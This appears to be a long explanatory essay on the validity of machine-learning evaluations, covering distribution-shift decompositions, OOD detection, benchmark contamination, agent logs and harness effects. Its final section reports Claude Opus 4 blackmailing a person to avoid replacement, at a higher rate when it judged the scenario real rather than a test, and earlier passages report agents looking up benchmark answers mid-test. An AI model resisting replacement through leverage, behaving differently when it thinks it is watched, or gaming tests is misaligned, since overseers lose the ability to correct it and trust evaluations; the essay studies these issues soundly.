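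The split is also unusually clean because accuracy fell by the same amount on both kinds. Suppose instead that accuracy stayed at 95% on easy cases and fell from 60% to 40% on hard ones, and that overall accuracy elsewhere was 62%. If the developer changes the mix first, the mix accounts for 14 points of the drop and lower accuracy for 12. If they change the accuracies first, the mix accounts for 22 points and lower accuracy for 4. Since neither order is more correct, *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here that gives 18 points for the mix and 8 for lower accuracy. This is a fair way to divide the total, but it is still a convention.

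### Why the 10 points stay ambiguous

In the original example, at least two very different stories fit the 10 points exactly.

In one, the right answers have changed because the new site uses a stricter definition. In 10 of every 100 cases of each kind, the model gives an answer that used to be correct but is now wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on easy cases and from 60% to 50% on hard ones.

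In the other, the right answers are the same but a shortcut has stopped working. Each input contains a marker that points to the right answer in 80% of home cases but only 40% of cases elsewhere. The model's accuracy depends on the marker as follows.

| | Marker points the right way | Marker points the wrong way | Average at home | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 100% | 75% | 95% | 85% |
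| Hard cases | 65% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

More labeled cases of the same sort would make these averages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The developer could test for a change in the right answers by having people relabel the home cases under the new site's rules. They could test for the shortcut by reversing the marker in each input and leaving everything else alone. If the model relies on the marker, its score will fall by 25 points when the marker is switched from right to wrong. Surrogate models can suggest which marker to try, and the developer can use matched pairs of inputs to run the test.

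The edit shows that the model uses the marker, but to know how much of the drop the marker explains, the developer also has to count how often it matches the correct answer in each place. In this example, it matches 40 percentage points less often elsewhere, and 40% of 25 points is 10 points, the full drop. This calculation assumes that the model responds to an edited marker as it would to a natural one. DeGrave and colleagues swapped text on COVID-19 X-rays but did not provide the count.

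Without such a test, an analyst may attribute any unexplained gap to the model. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) proposes checking credit-risk models for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributing any remaining gap to degradation of the model itself. If the records contained only the two kinds of case, this rule would attribute all 10 points to the model under either explanation.

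### A general method

Real cases rarely come sorted into kinds. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend the calculation to inputs of any sort. Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on home cases with input $x$, and $r_Q(x)$ its average loss on cases elsewhere with the same input. Comparing the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$:

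$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are how common the input is at home and elsewhere. An input gets a large weight in $S$ if it is common in both places and no weight if it is missing from either. The change in error, which Zhao writes as a single remainder, then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f) = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big)$$

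In the example, $S$ is 64% easy cases and 36% hard ones, and the parts come out as follows.

| Part | Reason for the extra errors | Points | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]$ | Familiar cases that the model finds hard are more common | 5.6 | Retrain with more weight on those cases |
| $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]$ | The model makes more errors on the same inputs | 10 | Collect new labels, or record a missing feature |
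| $\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]$ | The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent at home | 8.4 | Collect and label more of those cases |

The two parts that concern the mix add up to 14 points, as before. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that how the total is divided between the two parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

Nobody can draw cases from $S$ directly, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to guess which place an input came from. They use its guesses to reweight the cases, giving a home case more weight the more it looks like a case from elsewhere, and the reverse for cases from elsewhere. The average losses on the reweighted cases estimate the two middle quantities, $\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]$.

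The method works only if the populations overlap. If one hospital treats only adults and another only children, and age is part of the input, $S$ doesn't exist. Nobody can then tell how much of the drop came from treating children and how much from a change in how disease shows up in patients of the same age. The method also requires a loss that averages over cases, so it doesn't directly apply to an F1 score or to accuracy on the worst-served group.

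### Trying the method on known causes

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they constructed. They trained a model to predict employment from census data in West Virginia, leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to more errors on the same inputs, with a standard error of about 1, and 2.1 points to the different mix of inputs. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

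The diagnosis was useful, but it also shows how much the type of shift depends on which variables are recorded. Without education, people with the same record have different chances of being employed in the two states, which is concept shift. Adding education to the record reclassifies much of that difference as a change in the mix of people, which is covariate shift.

In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. Almost the whole drop, 17.2 points, came from unfamiliar cases, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely had too many young people, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Yet the largest part of that drop, 5.2 of 7.5 points, was still attributed to unfamiliar cases. The suggested remedy for those is new data, so a developer who followed the largest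 number would have collected data they didn't need.

Cai and colleagues used the satellite images from WILDS to compare ordinary training with DANN, which trains a network to learn features that look the same in old and new images. They applied the breakdown to each network's own features instead of the raw pixels.

| Source of the drop, in points | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder cases | 2.8 | 0.3 |
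| More errors on cases with the same features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or unfamiliar cases | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Both networks faced the same change in the data and lost about the same accuracy, but the cause looks like covariate shift for the ordinary network and mostly like concept shift for DANN. DANN had made the features of the new images resemble those of the training images, but these features no longer went with the same labels, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary network. The division of the loss between covariate shift and concept shift therefore reflects a model's features as well as the change in the data.

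### How common concept shift is

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Cai and colleagues' method to tabular data, records with fixed columns such as age and occupation. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records. Each row below gives the drop in accuracy for a well-tuned model and the share of that drop that came from more errors on the same inputs. The $R^2$ measures how well accuracy in the original place predicted accuracy in the new one, across 22 algorithms with many settings each.

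| Prediction and shift | Drop in points | Share from concept shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
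| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Among 169 pairs of places or times with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half the drop in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% in 70.2%, though the paper's introduction says it was the main cause in 80%. These figures cover only large drops, so they don't show how often shifts in general are mainly concept shift. The count is confusing because Liu and colleagues also give 169 as the number of all possible pairs in the settings they focused on. Many pairs share a starting state, so they aren't 169 independent pieces of evidence.

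The $R^2$ column helps explain why rankings held up so well on photographs. Original accuracy better predicted accuracy on the new data where a change in the mix of cases caused most of the drop, although that pattern comes from only two settings, and Liu and colleagues constructed one of them by resampling people by age. They suggest that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out important facts. A census record, for example, omits much of what determines a person's income. Photographs have less of this problem, because a photograph of a throne shows most of what makes it a throne.

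Liu and colleagues followed up one case, the drop in performance at predicting income between California and Puerto Rico. Using a simple decision tree, they found the largest disagreement among college-educated people in fields such as business, education and law. They guessed that language mattered in those jobs, so they added a census measure of English proficiency. This cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1, but made no significant difference for South Dakota.

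That doesn't prove that language caused the gap in Puerto Rico. Most people there mainly speak Spanish, so the new column may partly indicate who lives in a place with lower wages. One could check this by comparing Puerto Ricans who speak English well with similar Californians. If the model still overestimated the Puerto Ricans' incomes, the column was a proxy for something else.

Liu and colleagues also tried collecting 250 labeled cases from Puerto Rico. For the five types of model they tested, cases from the problem group helped more than cases chosen at random. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) develops formal tests for the same purpose. The tests search for subgroups where a model's performance changed greatly and check whether a shift in particular variables explains the change.

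In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the WhyShift paper, Liu and colleagues report that concept shift was again the most common type and that general-purpose algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

### When the records changed and the people didn't

All of these breakdowns rely on the recorded inputs being accurate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate real changes in a population from changes in how software records and processes data about it. Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave.

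If subscribers start listening less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening history and fills in zeros, but those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. Suppose 100 subscribers are inactive, with a 40% chance of leaving, and 900 are active, with a 5% chance. If the matching fails for half the active ones, the records will show 550 inactive subscribers, of whom about 11% will leave. This change in the relation between recorded activity and leaving looks like concept shift, although every subscriber is behaving as before.

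Retraining would be a poor response to this, since the new model would learn to ignore real inactivity and would be wrong again once someone fixed the software.

Leest and colleagues measured the error that results when a developer assumes the wrong source. They simulated both changes and estimated the model's new F1 score without new labels. One estimate reweighted old cases, which assumes that the population changed. Another used optimal transport to match new records to old ones and kept the old labels, which assumes that only the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate (F1 runs from 0 to 1).

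| What really changed | Assume the old score still holds | Assume the population changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A wrong assumption was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. When both changes happened together, so was either assumption alone.

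The proposed solution is to reproduce both the data fault and the population shift on old cases whose labels are known. Software logs often show which records failed to match or how out of date a figure was. The developer damages the old records at the same rate, reweights them to resemble the current population using columns the fault didn't affect, and scores the model on the result. To estimate how much a repair would help, the developer reruns the test without that fault.

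Leest and colleagues tried this on twelve public datasets, adding artificial faults to data with real differences between populations. When the fault was missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for ordinary reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. Taking the new population into account also gave better estimates of how much a repair would help, for every combination of dataset, fault and metric.

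The main experiments tested the method under favorable conditions because they assumed that someone had already identified each fault. Estimates got worse when some faults had not been identified. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, the method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The decline also occurred without the artificial faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause.

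The simulation showed that the most visible fault is not always the one to fix. In week 6, a failure affecting a substantial share of subscriber profiles had little effect on the predictions, while a changed payment code did more damage. In week 12, updating an old activity record would have lowered the F1 score.

### Whether new data are really out-of-distribution

Checking first whether the new cases are out-of-distribution (OOD) may not let a developer skip all this. Like Elangovan and colleagues, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found no agreed definition of OOD text. They distinguish background shift, in which features unrelated to the answer change, from semantic shift, in which the features that determine the answer change. Background shift occurs when a model trained on film reviews is given book reviews, and semantic shift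 occurs when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

One common detector flags a text if a language model assigns its wording a low probability, and another flags it if the classifier has low confidence in its answer. In tests, the first did better on nearly every background shift, and the second did better when new categories appeared. Whether a text is labeled OOD therefore depends on the detector, and the label may not matter. The results below are for the first detector, and its AUC measures how well it separates new texts from old ones.

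| Training texts | New texts | Detector's AUC | Accuracy on old texts | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.99 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.81 | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.95 | 90.1% | 67.5% |

The detector found the business reviews almost perfectly, and the model did slightly better on them than on film reviews. Between the two collections of sentence pairs, accuracy rose in one direction and fell by 22.6 points in the other.

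Detectors can also miss the texts that matter most. Arora and colleagues tested them on sets of examples that other researchers had designed to defeat shortcuts or expose weaknesses. In one set, a sentence contradicts another but differs from it only by an antonym. The detector that looks for improbable wording had an AUC of 0.05 on this set. It almost always rated these examples as more normal than the ordinary ones, because repeated words are easy to predict. The detector that looks for an unsure classifier had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to stay confident when the shortcut is wrong, because the misleading clue is still there.

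Materials science has the opposite problem. Many tests described as OOD use data that is not very new to the model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. They built more than 700 tests, each leaving one group of materials out of training, such as everything containing magnesium. One neural network, ALIGNN, had an $R^2$ above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left out a single element, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so on 68%.

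To explain this, Li and colleagues call a test set statistically OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data. They call it representationally OOD if its materials lie outside the region that the training data cover in the model's internal representation. Every test set was statistically OOD, but 76% of the materials with magnesium lay within the covered region, because the model had seen similar compounds of other elements. By contrast, 87% of the materials with oxygen lay outside it, and the $R^2$ on those was close to 0.

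Other researchers had reported that large models trained only on simpler materials could make accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements, and had described this as an emergent ability. Li and colleagues found that 92% of those materials lay within the region covered by the training data.

The distinction affects the remedy. More training data of the usual kind reduced errors within the covered region, but helped little or did harm outside it. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen, the average error on materials with hydrogen grew about fivefold. Some of these failures would still be easy to repair. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds but put them in roughly the right order, so a simple correction based on a few known oxygen compounds could remove much of the error.

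But coverage is only a rough guide. Li and colleagues reduced the representation to two dimensions and chose a cutoff for how densely training data must surround a new material for it to count as covered. Errors were larger on average in sparse areas, but density didn't reliably predict the error for a given material. Coverage is also measured in the model's own representation, which can be misleading. DANN, for example, made new satellite images look familiar in its representation but didn't classify them any better.

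### Matching the evidence and the remedy to the cause

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether the researcher has labeled data, only unlabeled data, or no data from the new setting. Unlabeled inputs can show that the mix of inputs has changed or that unfamiliar cases have appeared. Estimating accuracy from them requires an assumption about how inputs relate to answers, which the researcher can check only with labels from the new setting. Testing a suspected shortcut also requires editing the input.

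| Suspected cause | Evidence that would test it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The home score was too high | A search for test cases in the training data, and a retest on fresh home cases | Correct the score; the model may need no change |
| Familiar hard cases are more common | Inputs from the new place, and labels to check that accuracy on each kind is unchanged | Reweight the training data, or send hard cases to a person |
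| Some kinds of case were missing from training | Inputs from the new place, and labels to measure the errors | Collect and label those cases |
| The right answers changed | Labels from the new place for inputs that also occur at home | Retrain on new labels, or record a missing feature |
| The recording changed | Software logs, or the same cases recorded both ways | Repair the records |
| A shortcut stopped working | An edit to the suspected clue that leaves the rest of the input alone | Remove the clue, or add training cases where it misleads |

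Checking the logs and searching for leaked test cases makes sense as a first step, because neither needs new labels and a problem found by either would distort every later comparison. The next step would be to label a few hundred cases from the new place. Breaking down those cases can suggest which clues are worth editing.

Some questions can't be settled by collecting more data, including how much of a drop in accuracy counts as a failure. In the worked example, one developer might have promised 88% accuracy wherever people use the model, while another might have promised 95% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, in any mixture. On the same data, the whole 24-point drop counts against the first promise, but only 10 points count against the second, which implies 74% accuracy on the new mix. The developer therefore has to have stated which population the promise covered.

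## Language models and agents whose training data is unknown

To decide whether new data are out-of-distribution (OOD), a researcher normally compares them with the data a model learned from. Li and colleagues had the training data, so they could show that most magnesium compounds lay within the region it covered. The companies behind the leading language models don't publish the enormous collections of text and code used to train them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a question is unlike anything the model has seen, or whether the model has seen that exact question and its answer.

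A language model involves three distributions: the training data, the benchmark, and what people ask in everyday use. External validity compares the benchmark with everyday use, while OOD generalization compares the training data with everyday use. When a random split of one collection supplies both the training and test cases, these comparisons coincide, because a case unlike the training cases is also unlike the test cases. With a language model, though, a request to rewrite a cover letter may be nothing like the questions in a mathematics benchmark and still be very common in the training data, so a benchmark score can fail to carry over to requests that aren't OOD.

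### Use without a fixed distribution

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that developers can't simply assume a distribution of inputs for open-ended use. A developer can assign a probability to every possible input, but those probabilities need not match what people will type. In a conversation, each message a person sends depends on the model's last answer, the design of the app and what the person is trying to do.

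A new model gives different answers, so it also receives different messages. In the notation used for distribution shift, the error in use is not $R_Q(f)$ for some fixed $Q$ but

$$R_{Q_f}(f)$$

where $Q_f$ is the mix of inputs that people produce when they talk to model $f$. Two models that a benchmark tests on identical questions will meet different questions in use.

Mukundan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee unless the developer can justify the assumptions that connect it to future conversations. They allow that a narrow workflow may have a distribution worth estimating. A program that reads dates off one company's invoices would be an example. For broader uses, they recommend testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims.

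In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Some users left out information, the models misinterpreted some of what users wrote, and users didn't consistently follow good recommendations. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, so the experiment is better evidence of a gap between how well a model performs alone and how much it helps users than of harm to patients. The scenarios were the same with and without users, so the difficulty came from the conversation, which a benchmark of complete case descriptions leaves out.

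### Questions the model may have seen before

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines contamination as a model's exposure to benchmark data during training. Barz and Denzler could find the duplicates in CIFAR-100 because its training and test sets were both public. Researchers who can't search a model's training data often alter the test questions instead and check whether the score falls.

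The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which turned grade-school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problems, and fell when the numbers changed. Kearns cites it among several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes, such as a paraphrase or a new name, shifted scores drastically. The models that *GSM-Symbolic* tested are several generations old, so the size of their drops in score can't be used to predict how current models would do.

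Such a drop has at least three possible causes. The model may have memorized the original, it may be sensitive to details that don't matter, or the new version may be harder. The model can't have memorized questions written after its training ended, so they can help separate these causes. The scores below are made up.

| Questions | Original wording | Altered wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before training ended | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
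| Written after training ended | 76% | 74% | 2 points |

Altering the questions lowers the score by 2 points even when memory can't help, which suggests the other 8 points come from familiarity with the old wording. This assumes the alterations make both sets harder by the same amount. The comparison also can't detect what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task", because practice on similar problems helps with both the original and altered versions.

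What the drop means for validity depends on its cause and on whose definitions are in use.

| Approach | The model had memorized the answers | The model hadn't, but a change of name throws it off |
|---|---|---|
| Elangovan and colleagues | Internal, because the ability didn't produce the score | Internal, because names are no part of the task |
| Liao and colleagues | Internal, because training and test data overlap | External, because the altered questions are a different learning problem |
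| The view that the model learned the wrong thing | It learned answers instead of a method | It learned a rule that relies on irrelevant details |
| Freiesleben and Zezulka | Internal, because the test data aren't independent of the model | External or content, depending on the claim |

Under Liao and colleagues' scheme in particular, the same 8 points could be an internal or an external failure, depending on the contents of a dataset that only the developer can see.

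Completely new questions are a stronger test than altered ones. The makers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, keep some tasks hidden. They report top scores only on the hidden sets to reduce overfitting and contamination, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), their report on that year's competition. Their newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a partly hidden set of these games. Memorized answers can't easily explain that score, but the model could still have practiced on the public games, and the score also depended heavily on how the testers ran the model.

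### From a score to an ability, and from an ability to use

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A score usually records only whether the agent succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators also need to read the log, which records what the agent received, did and produced.

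In their argument, internal validity links the score to a capability, and external validity links that capability to usefulness in the real world. They credit the distinction to Campbell and Stanley, but what they call internal validity is closer to what Shadish and colleagues call construct validity. They treat safety separately, because an agent can finish a task correctly and still do something dangerous in the process.

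Logs show that some agents scored too high because they looked up answers during the test. Some coding agents found bug fixes in the project's change history, which included later versions of the code. Cybersecurity agents found answers to their challenges in blog posts, and web-browsing agents went to the site that hosted the benchmark's data. Searching the training data would not detect this kind of contamination.

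Other scores were too low. A scoring bug caused one benchmark to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Agents have also lost points because the test environment lacked a tool they needed, or because they refused a task and the grader counted the refusal as inability.

#### The airline test

Kirgis and colleagues apply their method to τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated airline passenger. The agent has to follow a policy document and make the right changes to a database. The usual measure is called pass^k, which counts how reliably an agent succeeds at the same task. If $n_i$ is the number of attempts at task $i$ and $c_i$ the number that succeed, then over $T$ tasks

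$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k}$$

With five attempts per task and $k=5$, this is the share of tasks that the agent gets right on all five attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would score only 33%.

The researchers examined results from 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated passenger ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors. Removing all 25 raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

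These two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. A score that low could mean that no agent could fairly pass the tasks, or only that they were very hard, and the researchers had started their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. Removing tasks chosen this way would raise the average even if nothing were wrong with them. The result is more credible because the researchers checked each question by hand and later learned that another group had independently found many of the same faults.

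A search that starts from failures is also likely to miss tasks that are too easy to pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. Such an agent would pass those tasks five times out of five. If these were the same 50 tasks, it would have beaten the average of the 13 models.

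To assess external validity, Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated passenger pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but passengers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a wrongful refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often. Real customers may push harder and more often than the simulated ones, and the two models would then perform differently. This is another form of Pearl and Bareinboim's reweighting, since the benchmark contains the difficult cases but may contain too few. The factor of four is a rough estimate because it comes from only 13 tasks and an AI judge decided when an agent had given in.

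The simulated customers are another weak point. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared them with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a shopping version of τ-Bench. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. Simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Testing with them underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction wouldn't fix the scores.

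#### One token limit, two kinds of validity

In a footnote, Kirgis and colleagues concede that the boundary between internal and external validity depends on what a benchmark is for. Their example is a limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the limit stops the agent halfway through, the score understates that ability. This is a problem of internal validity. But if the benchmark is meant to measure only one model with one set of tools and one token limit, the score is correct. The limit then matters only when someone applies the score to an attacker with a higher token limit, and this is a problem of external validity.

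The difference can be large in practice, because cybersecurity agents have kept performing better as evaluators allowed them many times more tokens. The footnote is a major concession to Freiesleben and Zezulka's argument that validity belongs to a claim, because the agent, the limit and the failed attempts are the same in both cases.

### The same puzzles in two test setups

ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests models with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to choose what to write in its notes and carry forward. The other harness, the "provider adapter", lets a model use features its developer built. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier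 work.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it did so only with the adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

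The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had already complained that the standard setup understated its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and compress long conversations. The company had been puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize also measured a similar effect and now reports both scores.

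According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. The 100% with the adapter supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and the standard harness's 70.3% underestimates that ability because of how the test is run. The 100% doesn't support the claim that the model can keep track of a long game without special support. A company that plans to use the model through its own simple software should expect something closer to the standard result.

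Mixing the two harnesses produces a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. In the standard harness alone, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Neither score shows whether performance carries over to real work. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

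### Passing the tests and doing the job

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, examined whether the projects would accept such solutions. They recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, from three of the projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them.

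METR therefore measured each model against that 68%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would not accept roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

The gap is real, but the figure of 24 points is less precise than it looks. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjustment relies on a human acceptance rate of 68%, which comes from only 47 solutions and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The published error bars leave this out. Recalculating with an acceptance rate of 55% gives a gap of about 16 points, and 81% gives about 30.

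The maintainers rejected some code because it was clumsy or ignored the project's conventions, and some because it broke something else or didn't fix the problem despite passing the tests. Code that passes without fixing the problem shows that the tests don't always measure what the benchmark is meant to measure. Objections to style show only that maintainers have requirements that the benchmark doesn't cover.

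METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for agents in late 2026. METR also found that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappears if the analysis includes only models that were state of the art at release.

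Automated tests can also reject correct solutions. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. METR's maintainers looked at some failed solutions to 27 of the problems and found a valid one for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share with a wrongly rejected solution could be as high as about 19%.

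#### Two models that tie on benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models more directly by giving them its own work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include graphic design and planning research projects, and the graders hold the results to the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

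New versions of both models came out the next month. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the group's standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds are comparable, one company's new model had improved a great deal at this work and the other's had not improved at all, a difference that the index barely showed.

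An average over many benchmarks can hide a difference that matters to one employer, just as an overall leaderboard can hide differences between languages. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the broader gap between benchmarks and work: benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often aim to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing models with people, and developers sometimes train for the test. The models in the November round tended to reuse existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings, all weaknesses that a test with definite answers may not detect.

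Epoch's test also has a problem of external validity, because it covers only one small organization's work, judged by that organization's standards. A law firm might find the two models equally good, or prefer the other one. But the test is far better evidence than the index for deciding which model Epoch should use.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Campbell and Stanley's four threats to external validity included people's reactions to the experiment itself. Pupils who know that researchers are watching may work harder than usual, so a teaching method that succeeds in the study may work less well in an ordinary classroom. A language model can also react to a test if something in the prompt reveals that it is a test.

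*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) describes experiments that put models into invented crises at a company. In one, Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and had the means to blackmail the person responsible. In one version of this experiment, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the person in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

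If the model's conclusion caused the difference, tests could be badly misleading. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests as tests and mistakes 10% of similar real situations for tests. At the observed rates of misbehavior, it would misbehave in 16% of tests and 50% of real situations. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the model's conclusions, so the model may have been more likely to call a scenario fake in runs where it was already inclined to behave well. A better experiment would randomly add or remove signs of a test and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

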